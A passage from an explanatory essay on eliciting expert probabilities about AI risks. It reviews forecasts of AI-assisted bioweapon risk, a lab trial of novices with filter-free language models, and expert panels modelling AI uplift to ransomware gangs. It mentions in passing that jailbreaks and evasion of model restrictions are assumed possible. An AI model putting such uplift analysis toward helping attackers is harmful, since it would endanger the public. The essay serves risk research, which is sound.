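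The study strengthens the case that pooled human judgment can produce meaningful probabilities, at least for questions that resolve soon. But traders get frequent feedback and can profit from correcting each other's mistakes. Forecasters of human extinction by 2100 don't get frequent feedback, and no one could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. Good calibration at 20% or 60% also doesn't show that a forecast of 0.01% is accurate. By the same arithmetic as for reactor accidents, it would take about 30,000 independent events forecast at 0.01%, none of which happened, to rule out a true rate of 0.01% or more with 95% confidence.

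### Asking for very small probabilities

Most people rarely need to distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%, and their estimates of such small probabilities can depend heavily on the format of the question. Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed members of the public, asking some for the risk of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as 1 in 1,000. According to a reader in the discussion of FRI's announcement, the estimates given as odds were about six orders of magnitude lower, a difference that would turn 1% into 1 in 100 million.

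People who see a percentage scale may tend to choose a number between 1 and 99, or the examples of very rare events that can accompany a question about odds may lower the answers. These explanations call for different remedies, and a fair test would show the same examples in both formats.

An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it would be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader answered that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If experts' answers fell by a factor of only 100, their median for extinction caused by AI would drop from 3% to 0.03%. An organiser could guard against this by asking each question in both formats and sending the answers back to any expert whose two answers conflict.

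#### The choice of pooling rule

Even if every expert states exactly what they believe, the pooled figure depends on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%. The mean is 0.44%, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three numbers) is 0.11%. The mean is about four times the geometric mean.

The next table shows what happens if one of the three experts changes their answer.

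| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.44% | 0.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.00005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.43% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer and hardly changes when the lowest one falls a hundredfold. The geometric mean is sensitive to both, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest answer becomes more extreme, which limits the effect of careless extreme answers but also of an extreme answer that happens to be right.

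If a decision maker thinks that each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct summary. Cooke's linear pool also gives the mean for a single event when the experts have equal weights. The geometric mean makes more sense if experts' errors tend to be multiplicative, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The choice matters most when opinions are far apart. For the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, at 0.12% and 20%, the mean is 10% and the geometric mean is 1.5%.

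The choice of rule for combining answers also makes published figures hard to compare. The 2025 survey of AI risks reported means, whereas FRI reports medians for the tournament, so part of any difference between their results may come from how the answers were combined. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see the answers, and publish the individual answers so that readers can apply a different one.

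## Forecasts of AI and biological risk, tested against a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site ran a laboratory trial to test whether AI helps untrained people with the kind of work that making a biological weapon would require. FRI asked 77 people to predict the result, and they expected AI to help much more than it did. In an earlier FRI study, experts had underestimated how soon AI would improve on written tests by years.

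### A threshold AI had already passed

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the earlier study in July 2025 and summarised it in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

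The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain ability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The experts' median forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in that scenario.

Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, explains that the jump to 1.5% prompted the researchers to check how good AI already was. Together with SecureBio, which tests AI models on biology, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

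So should we now read the experts' estimate as 1.5%? Let c be the probability that AI reaches the threshold in time, and r the risk of an epidemic if it doesn't. An expert who gives both median figures, and is consistent, must believe that

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Since r can't be negative, c can't be more than 20%. Such an expert thought the condition unlikely, and when it came true they should have changed their forecast to 1.5%, unless they had learned something else in the meantime.

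FRI's next survey suggests people did not reason this way. It took place after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, and some members may not have known about the test. Others may have decided the test meant less than they had thought, now that AI had passed it. In either case, the 1.5% was a poor prediction of what informed people would believe once the condition was met.

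The experts also forecast the effect of safeguards. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The study has no seed questions to test this estimate, and a year without an epidemic would be almost equally likely whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

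### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

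Over eight weeks, each participant could spend up to 156 hours on five tasks that used low-risk materials to stand in for parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out their own methods and supplies. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers specified before the trial began, was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

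Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size (P = 0.759).

These numbers are so small that, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The trial was large enough for the success rates the researchers had planned for, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but not for the rates they found. If language models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from about 6.6% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

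Other measures were more favourable to AI. People with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and they kept cells alive and growing more often (69% against 55%). Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the main measure. The trial makes a large effect unlikely but leaves a modest one quite plausible, so it does not prove that AI gave no help.

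The trial may also understate what the same models could do for people who use them more skillfully. It measured people and models together, and 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

### What the forecasters had expected

FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the respondents' median forecasts for the three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table shows the second figure divided by the first.

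| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

The forecast of 27% for people with language models was far too high. If that had been their true success rate, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur less than once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that result would occur about three times in a thousand. The forecast of 12% for the internet-only group was much better, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

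It is less clear that the forecasters misjudged how much AI multiplies a novice's chances of success. They expected success to slightly more than double, which is within the trial's 95% range for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The trial does contradict a gain of 15 percentage points. The virologists' forecasts of success rates were the least accurate, but they also expected the smallest proportional gain, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks. The virologists seem to have badly overrated beginners, perhaps because the work has become routine for them, but to have been fairly realistic about how much a chatbot helps.

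Parry and colleagues emphasise that the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts, but the evidence for this is weak. The differences between the superforecasters and the two expert groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.73 for the internet-only forecast and P = 0.24 for the forecast with language models). The virologists' forecast for language models was higher than everyone else's, and this difference came closest to significance (P = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the respondents, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order. The forecasts were also compared with only one trial, and the experts would look better if a few more novices had succeeded in it.

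### Scoring respondents on 12 questions

Parry and colleagues then looked for a link between skill at predicting the trial and beliefs about outbreaks. They ranked respondents on 12 questions whose answers had become known, using a score that rewards quantiles that are both accurate and informative.

One common rule of this kind gives each quantile a penalty in proportion to its distance from the true value. For the median, the penalty is half the distance. For a 95% quantile, it is 0.05 times the distance if the true value is lower and 0.95 times the distance if the true value is higher, because the expert said that a higher value was very unlikely. For a 5% quantile, the two factors change places. Here is how three invented forecasts of the 5.2% result would score, with low penalties being better:

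| Forecast | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and fairly narrow | 2% | 8% | 20% | 2.3 |
| High and narrow | 15% | 27% | 40% | 22 |
| High and wide | 1% | 27% | 60% | 14 |

The last two forecasters have the same best guess, but the one who expressed more uncertainty gets a smaller penalty. Cooke's calibration score would depend only on which interval the true value fell into, whereas the penalty here also depends on how far off the range was.

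The top fifth of the ranking had 15 people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary. FRI had asked all respondents for the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The table gives the medians before and after respondents learned the trial's results.

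| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 most accurate | 0.18% | 0.10% |

The first column does not show that better forecasters are less worried, because the respondents' answers varied so widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. If answers are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the published quartiles, 15 respondents picked at random would have a median between about 0.04% and 0.5% in two out of three draws, so a median of 0.18% is unremarkable. As in FRI's 2022 tournament, accuracy on questions with known answers did not distinguish respondents who were more worried from those who were less so.

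The 12 questions used to identify the best forecasts of the trial also overlap, because their answers depended on the same few novices and the same models. Anyone who expected the novices to struggle would have done well on several questions.

#### What changed after the results

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell slightly, from a starting figure that a footnote gives as 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on which respondents are counted. A modest change seems reasonable for cautious and bold forecasters alike, since the trial concerned only one of the many things that have to go right for an attacker.

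 An attacker would also need the intention, the materials and a way past any safeguards, none of which the trial measured.

The estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial results, but respondents also saw each other's forecasts. RAND's students converged after seeing only each other's answers, so it is hard to know how much of the convergence here came from the results.

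FRI also asked respondents how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the earlier panel's 1.25% for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza. Respondents thus treated laboratory skill as relevant to the risk but far from decisive, since a fivefold gain in success only about doubled their estimate.

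### Opposite errors

Experts in the first study expected AI to pass a test later than it did, while respondents in the second overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. If an analyst had concluded from the first study that experts are too conservative about AI and scaled up the second set of forecasts to compensate, those forecasts would have been even less accurate.

Both errors make sense if people treated the test as a stand-in for practical ability. The first panel expected that models would take a long time to reach high scores and would be dangerous once they did. Models had reached those scores by the time of the second survey, and a respondent who took them at face value would expect novices to benefit. The trial suggests that the link between test scores and practical help is weak, at least for mid-2025 models and beginners. The first panel's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% relies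 on the same link, so the trial gives some reason to doubt that figure too.

#### Evidence since the trial

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the respondents' forecasts for one can't be checked yet. After learning the 2025 results, they expected a success rate with language models of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of their answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, suspiciously close to the results they had just seen. Even if the true rate were 7%, the results of such trials would range from about 3% to 12% by chance.

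The 7% figure may be too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One core task began with choosing materials, which could be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted only four of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen wrongly. The notebooks showed that 31 had used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

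Studies of computer-based tasks show larger effects than the laboratory trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology and programming, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. A robot needs no manual skill from its user, so a trial of novices working at the bench can't show how much AI would help someone with a robot.

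Opinion is still divided on the hands-on part of the work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

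### Why seed questions are hard to write for AI risks

The questions about the trial were the kind that Cooke and Goossens consider the best seed questions, but they did little to help decide whose estimate of outbreak risk to trust. Some of the reasons for this would apply to almost any panel on AI.

Harmful events are too rare to use for scoring forecasters. In October 2026, after a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of plague, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 0.7% chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0% (Alexander 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). Unlike most questions about AI disasters, this question is about harm and will have an answer within a year. But there will probably be no more than 1,000 deaths, and that result would be consistent with every figure in the range.

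Answers about AI also go out of date. A glacier measured in 2010 is still much the same when experts estimate its future, but four new leading models came out while the novices were in the laboratory, according to one of the trial's designers, writing for METR (2026). A forecaster who correctly expected little help from the models of mid-2025 may have understood a lasting obstacle, such as the difficulty of manual work, or may have underrated AI in general and been lucky that the models still gave bad advice. Both kinds of forecaster would get the same score, but only the first deserves more weight in a forecast for 2028.

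Writing more questions doesn't necessarily add much information. METR's author notes that scores on many tests appear highly correlated across subjects, so an expert who foresees one jump in ability will tend to get them all right. The trial has the same problem on a smaller scale. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four.

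A question can't test an expert's judgment if the expert has already read the answer, and many AI results appear online as soon as they exist. Organisers can use unpublished results instead, but the people who know most about a model's abilities often work for the company that built it or the group that tested it, so they may have seen those results too. An organiser has to exclude them or accept that their scores are meaningless.

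Finally, researchers can mostly measure models' ability, and experts need to know the tests to predict the scores. *LABBench2* (2026) tested models on the same families of biology tasks as an older test, but in a more realistic form, with open answers and files to search. Accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model. An expert who was right about the biology could still have misjudged those scores by overlooking the change of format. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) introduces a review of how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

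### Possible seed questions

A panel on AI and biological risk would still have some possible sources of questions. The table rates five of them on how closely they relate to harm, how many questions they could supply and how independent the answers would be.

| Candidate | Relevance to harm | Number | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished results of laboratory trials | Moderate | Very few trials | Low within a trial |
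| Unreleased tests of new models | Low | Many | Low |
| Counts of attempted misuse | Moderate | Few | Moderate |
| Outbreaks and laboratory accidents | High for spread, none for AI | Some | High |
| Results of ordinary experiments | Low | Hundreds | High |

Trial results are the best of these for judging what AI adds to a person's skill, but they are scarce. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that only one of seven leading AI companies had published a trial of this kind, in which groups of eight to ten people drafted plans on paper. Panel organisers should also prefer outcomes that many participants reach, because when only four or five people succeed, even an expert who knows the true rate can't predict the result well.

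The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year. If each trial supplied two fairly independent seeds, one on how novices do without AI and one on the difference AI makes, ten seeds would take five trials. At the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost, five would cost $9.5 million, and the first answers would be two years old when the last came in. Adding more models to a trial costs little, but the results would share a comparison group and so be less independent. Trials with trained biologists, or in chemistry, would add more independent seeds.

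Tests of unreleased models are far more common. When SecureBio gave an unreleased model a test of common laboratory methods, for example, the model scored 56.2%. An organiser could have asked experts to predict that score before it was published. The organiser would have had to specify how to count refusals, because another model scored higher on the items it answered but refused more than half of the test. Without a rule, two different answers would have been defensible. Seed questions of this kind would test whether an expert follows AI progress closely, but would reveal very little about whether the expert understands epidemics.

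Counts of attempted misuse are relevant to how many people want to do harm, which the tests don't measure. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. But a forecast of next year's count would depend as much on the company's detection methods and its willingness to publish as on the number of attempts. Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If the underlying rate stayed at five, the next count would be between two and nine about nine times in ten. A seed question on this count would be fairer if the company fixed its counting rules in advance.

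Ordinary experiments could supply many seed questions. *SciPredict* (2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts answered only about 20% correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable. Questions like these could identify biologists who recognise the limits of their own knowledge, as long as the organiser uses unpublished results.

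None of the five candidates would justify weighting experts on the overall probability of an AI-assisted epidemic. They would be more useful if the panel split that probability into parts, as reactor analysts did with accidents, and asked separately how many people will try, how many of them will succeed because of AI, and how far an outbreak would spread. An organiser could then score misuse specialists on incident counts, laboratory scientists on trials and epidemiologists on outbreaks. The experts would still have to judge how the parts depend on each other, and no candidate in the table would test that judgment. For example, better models might attract more people who want to misuse them.

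## Expert panels on AI and cybercrime

In two studies published in 2025, the organisation SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals. Cybercrime happens every day, so the experts had many figures on it, and probably more evidence than a panel on AI-assisted epidemics would have. But they had almost no figures on what AI contributes to cybercrime, so they had to reason from AI's scores on security tests.

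### The IDEA protocol

Both studies followed the IDEA protocol, named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study a question and answer it alone. They then see each other's answers and discuss them. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates with a formula. The experts talk to each other directly, unlike in the original Delphi method, but they don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

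In the full form of the protocol, experts give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. An expert judging a gang's chance of breaking into a company might answer 30%, 70% and 45%, with 80% confidence. Experts choose their own range and then state their confidence in it, whereas experts on Cooke's panels give values for fixed probabilities.

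Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say that this format reduces overconfidence. The format may also help with O'Hagan's worry that people read "95%" as "very likely", because experts don't have to fit their range to a set percentage. But the analyst still treats an expert's stated 80% as an 80% probability, and only seed questions could show whether that figure is accurate.

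### A pilot with five test problems

The first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), was a pilot about criminals attacking a large company. It covered one step of the attack, developing and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put the criminals' chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. The experts estimated how much that chance would rise if the criminals had unrestricted use of an AI with a certain level of skill.

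To define that skill, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five problems, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and told the experts to assume that each in turn was the hardest the AI could reliably solve.

Nine of the 20 invited experts attended the two-hour online workshop. They split into two groups and had 15 minutes per problem, including five for discussion. For each problem they gave a single probability instead of the four-part answer. Two people left after an hour, and the team discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the three hardest problems therefore come from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B.

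The table shows the averages of the final answers, calculated from the individual estimates that the team published.

| Hardest problem the AI can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

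For the hardest problem, the members of Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both members of Group B answered 38%. The overall average of 58% was not close to any member's answer.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition problems are isolated puzzles, whereas real attacks involve many connected difficulties, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. The laboratory trial in biology partly supports Group B, because models with high test scores gave novices little measurable help. But criminals who can already program may benefit more from AI than students in a laboratory.

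It is unclear whether the discussions made the groups' answers diverge. Their first answers on the 42-minute problem already differed, averaging 43% in Group A and 27% in Group B, but by then each group had discussed the easiest problem. Splitting the experts was useful either way, because if the team had run only Group B, it would have found almost perfect agreement that even a very capable AI makes little difference. As with RAND's students, agreement within a group did not show that its answer was right.

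Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the problem every time or only once. Some also pointed out that a problem can take humans a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. This may be why Group A's estimate was lower for the third problem than for the second. Other participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each problem because the problems came in order of difficulty.

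### From one step to a year's damage

In December 2025 SaferAI published models of whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from a type of attack as

damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They built nine such models, ranging from simple email fraud to espionage by states. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them, and language models playing the part of experts did so in the other eight. In the human panel's scenario, gangs of roughly ten people use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it.

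#### The starting figures

The team first estimated each factor for a world without AI. Nobody publishes the number of such gangs, so the team worked it out in steps:

- about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks;
- about 200 of them are gangs of the right size;
- 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, which leaves 80;
- 40% of those both lock files and steal data, which leaves 32;
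- 29% of those break in by the method in the scenario, which leaves about ten.

The team consulted published figures for the share that both lock files and steal data. These ranged from 30% to 96%, partly because they measured different things. Choosing 80% instead of 40% would have doubled the number of gangs. The team gave a 90% range of 1 to 40 gangs, and reached the upper end by setting several of the shares high at once. As with the ice sheets, several high values together are less likely than any one of them alone. However, the range does not include any uncertainty about the starting figure of 700.

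The team estimated 150 attempts a year from the gang's working time, 350 from records of past attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep the gang together. It settled on 200. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine technical steps of an attack gives a success rate of about 6%, or 13 successful attacks per gang per year. The calculation from past attacks had assumed about 35 successful attacks. A gap this large is unsurprising with such poor data, but it shows that the baseline was uncertain before anyone considered AI.

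One specialist reviewed each set of starting figures. To test whether such reviews work, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and the reasons given for them. According to Murray and colleagues, the reviewer objected to all three. This is good evidence that the reviewer read carefully, but it comes from one person and three numbers. The test also showed only that the reviewer noticed departures from the team's own estimates, which might themselves be wrong.

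#### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the main panel, and nine took part. They judged ten factors: the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, six steps of an attack, and two kinds of cost to the victim. They made 50 estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate had four parts, so an expert had to supply 200 numbers with written reasons, then revise them in a second round. The work took weeks, and the team reduced it by leaving out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

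Each factor was linked to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench uses real security flaws that researchers had reported for a reward. Neither benchmark tests skills such as persuasion, which a gang needs to get paid.

Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. Some experts expected AI to automate the most time-consuming work, allowing many more attacks. Others replied that gangs limit their attacks to avoid attention from the police. On the number of gangs, some argued that the main obstacle for newcomers is getting established criminals to accept them, which AI can't change. The probability that a victim pays was among the most disputed. AI might help a gang negotiate in a foreign language, but payment also depends on company policy. The experts also found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a test of technical skill.

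#### Pooling by simulation

The analysts fitted a curve to each four-part answer. For counts and costs, they used one with a lower limit a, an upper limit b and a most likely value m, whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's best guess is 10 gangs and the fitted limits are 1 and 61, the mean is 17. A high upper limit can therefore raise the expected damage well above an estimate based on the best guesses alone.

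To combine the experts' estimates, a computer picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves. It multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. This is equivalent to averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights, the version of equal weighting that did well on the scored panels.

Taking all the factors from the same expert matters because an expert who gives a high answer on one factor may do so on the others too, and the simulation preserves this pattern. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with 100 attempts each and another expects 100 gangs with 1,000 attempts each. Their totals are 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, which average 50,500. Averaging each factor first would give 55 gangs with 550 attempts each, or 30,250 attempts in total.

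### Consistency and spread

Experts disagreed much more about counts and costs than about probabilities. Their disagreement about counts and costs also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly an effect of the scale. A probability can't exceed 100%, so an expert who starts from 60% can't double it, but an expert can multiply the number of attacks by ten.

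The high answers had a large effect on the result. In the pooled distribution, the mean damage with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because it depended mostly on a minority of very high ones. A reader who sees only the mean could mistake it for a typical outcome.

Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability on one factor.

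The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A low correlation could mean that an expert ignores the possibility of being wrong, or that the expert knows more than the others and is rightly confident, like the one expert on the dry deposition panel whose answers fitted the measurements. The team acknowledges that this does not test calibration, since all nine experts may be far from the truth.

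### How errors multiply

Multiplying factors also multiplies their errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The yearly damage is $20 million. If experts estimate each of the four factors at twice its true value, they get $320 million, which is 16 times the true figure.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the four errors are independent, the typical error of the product, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows with the square root of the number of factors. It is therefore much smaller than if all four errors were in the same direction.

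| Typical error in each of four factors | Product, independent errors | Product, all errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |

The experts inferred almost everything from the same two benchmarks, so there is good reason to fear errors in the same direction. Someone who overrates what the scores mean for real attacks will probably do so for every factor. In the pilot, the two groups' answers for the hardest problem differed by a factor of 1.9 on a single step. If they had differed as much on four factors, their estimates of the damage would have differed by a factor of about 13.

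The overall probability of success is also a product, of the probabilities for each step, so small errors compound. If nine steps each succeed 80% of the time, the overall chance is 13%, compared with 23% if each succeeds 85% of the time.

Comparing damage with and without AI removes some of these errors. If the true number of gangs is 20 instead of the estimated 10, both damage figures double and their ratio stays the same. But errors in estimating AI's effect remain. Suppose AI is estimated to raise the number of gangs by 30%, attempts by 50%, the chance of success by 40% and the damage per success by 20%. Total damage would rise to 3.3 times its level without AI. If each of those increases is really half as large, it would rise to only 1.9 times that level.

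### Why publish the numbers?

Neither study reports any seed questions. The experts prepared for the December study with "simple calibration exercises", but the team reports no scores from them and weighted everyone equally. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect an AI's benchmark scores to uplift, the increase that access to AI causes in a factor such as the number of attacks. For now, they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

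The team published the numbers anyway so that other experts can see exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates. In the estimate of the number of gangs, for example, a reader who thinks one of the shares should be 80% rather than 40% can replace it and see what changes. That would be impossible if the team had only called the threat "significant". The team also points to nuclear power and aviation, where safety methods developed over decades from imperfect beginnings.

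The team thinks the models can already help rank risks and show whether those risks are rising or falling. That is plausible for changes within one scenario. Ranking different scenarios would require the errors to be similar in all of them, and the human panel studied only one.

The organisers could have asked seed questions about the starting figures, because police operations and leaks sometimes reveal a criminal organisation's records. For example, it emerged that LockBit, which supplied ransomware to other criminals, had about 190 such partners before police disrupted it in 2024. An organiser with access to such records before publication could ask experts to estimate the number of partners, victims or payments. This would test the experts on counts, where they disagreed most, though not on the effect of AI.

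The closest test of that effect would be a trial that compares attackers with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such trials. The trials are expensive, can't realistically include the most skilled state attackers, and only measure existing models.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Some critics would rather show experts everything known about an AI model and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. They doubt that multiplying separate factors can describe how criminals and defenders react to each other. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, but companies will also spend more on security if losses grow, and the easiest targets will run out.

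If AI triples attempts from 2,000 to 6,000 and doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%, successful attacks rise from 100 to 600. But if companies improve their defences in response and the chance of success falls to 4%, only 240 attacks succeed. The model's assumptions that defences stay the same and that criminals can get around any restrictions on the AI both tend to raise the estimate. The model also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and may underestimate rare disasters, which tends to lower the estimate.

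Critics also argue persuasively that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The organisers chose how to combine the steps, so a precise-looking result can hide the most important dispute.

Murray and colleagues argue for the detailed approach. They say that narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step contributes most to the risk. A defender can use that information, but not a single figure for total damage. Experts asked for the total may also be imagining quite different attacks without noticing. But Murray and colleagues concede that dividing an attack into steps can leave out routes an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole.

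Organisers could use both approaches by asking each expert for the total before the detailed questions, then comparing it with the product of that expert's answers. A large gap would show that the expert had overlooked something or that the model was incomplete. This would add one question to the existing 50.

### What models have reached, and what crime figures show

AI models soon reached some of the ability levels that the experts considered in 2025. According to Murray and colleagues, leading models solved about 20% of Cybench early that year. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 problems Anthropic tested it on. It solved almost all of those that had taken the fastest humans less than 21 minutes, half of those that had taken 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones.

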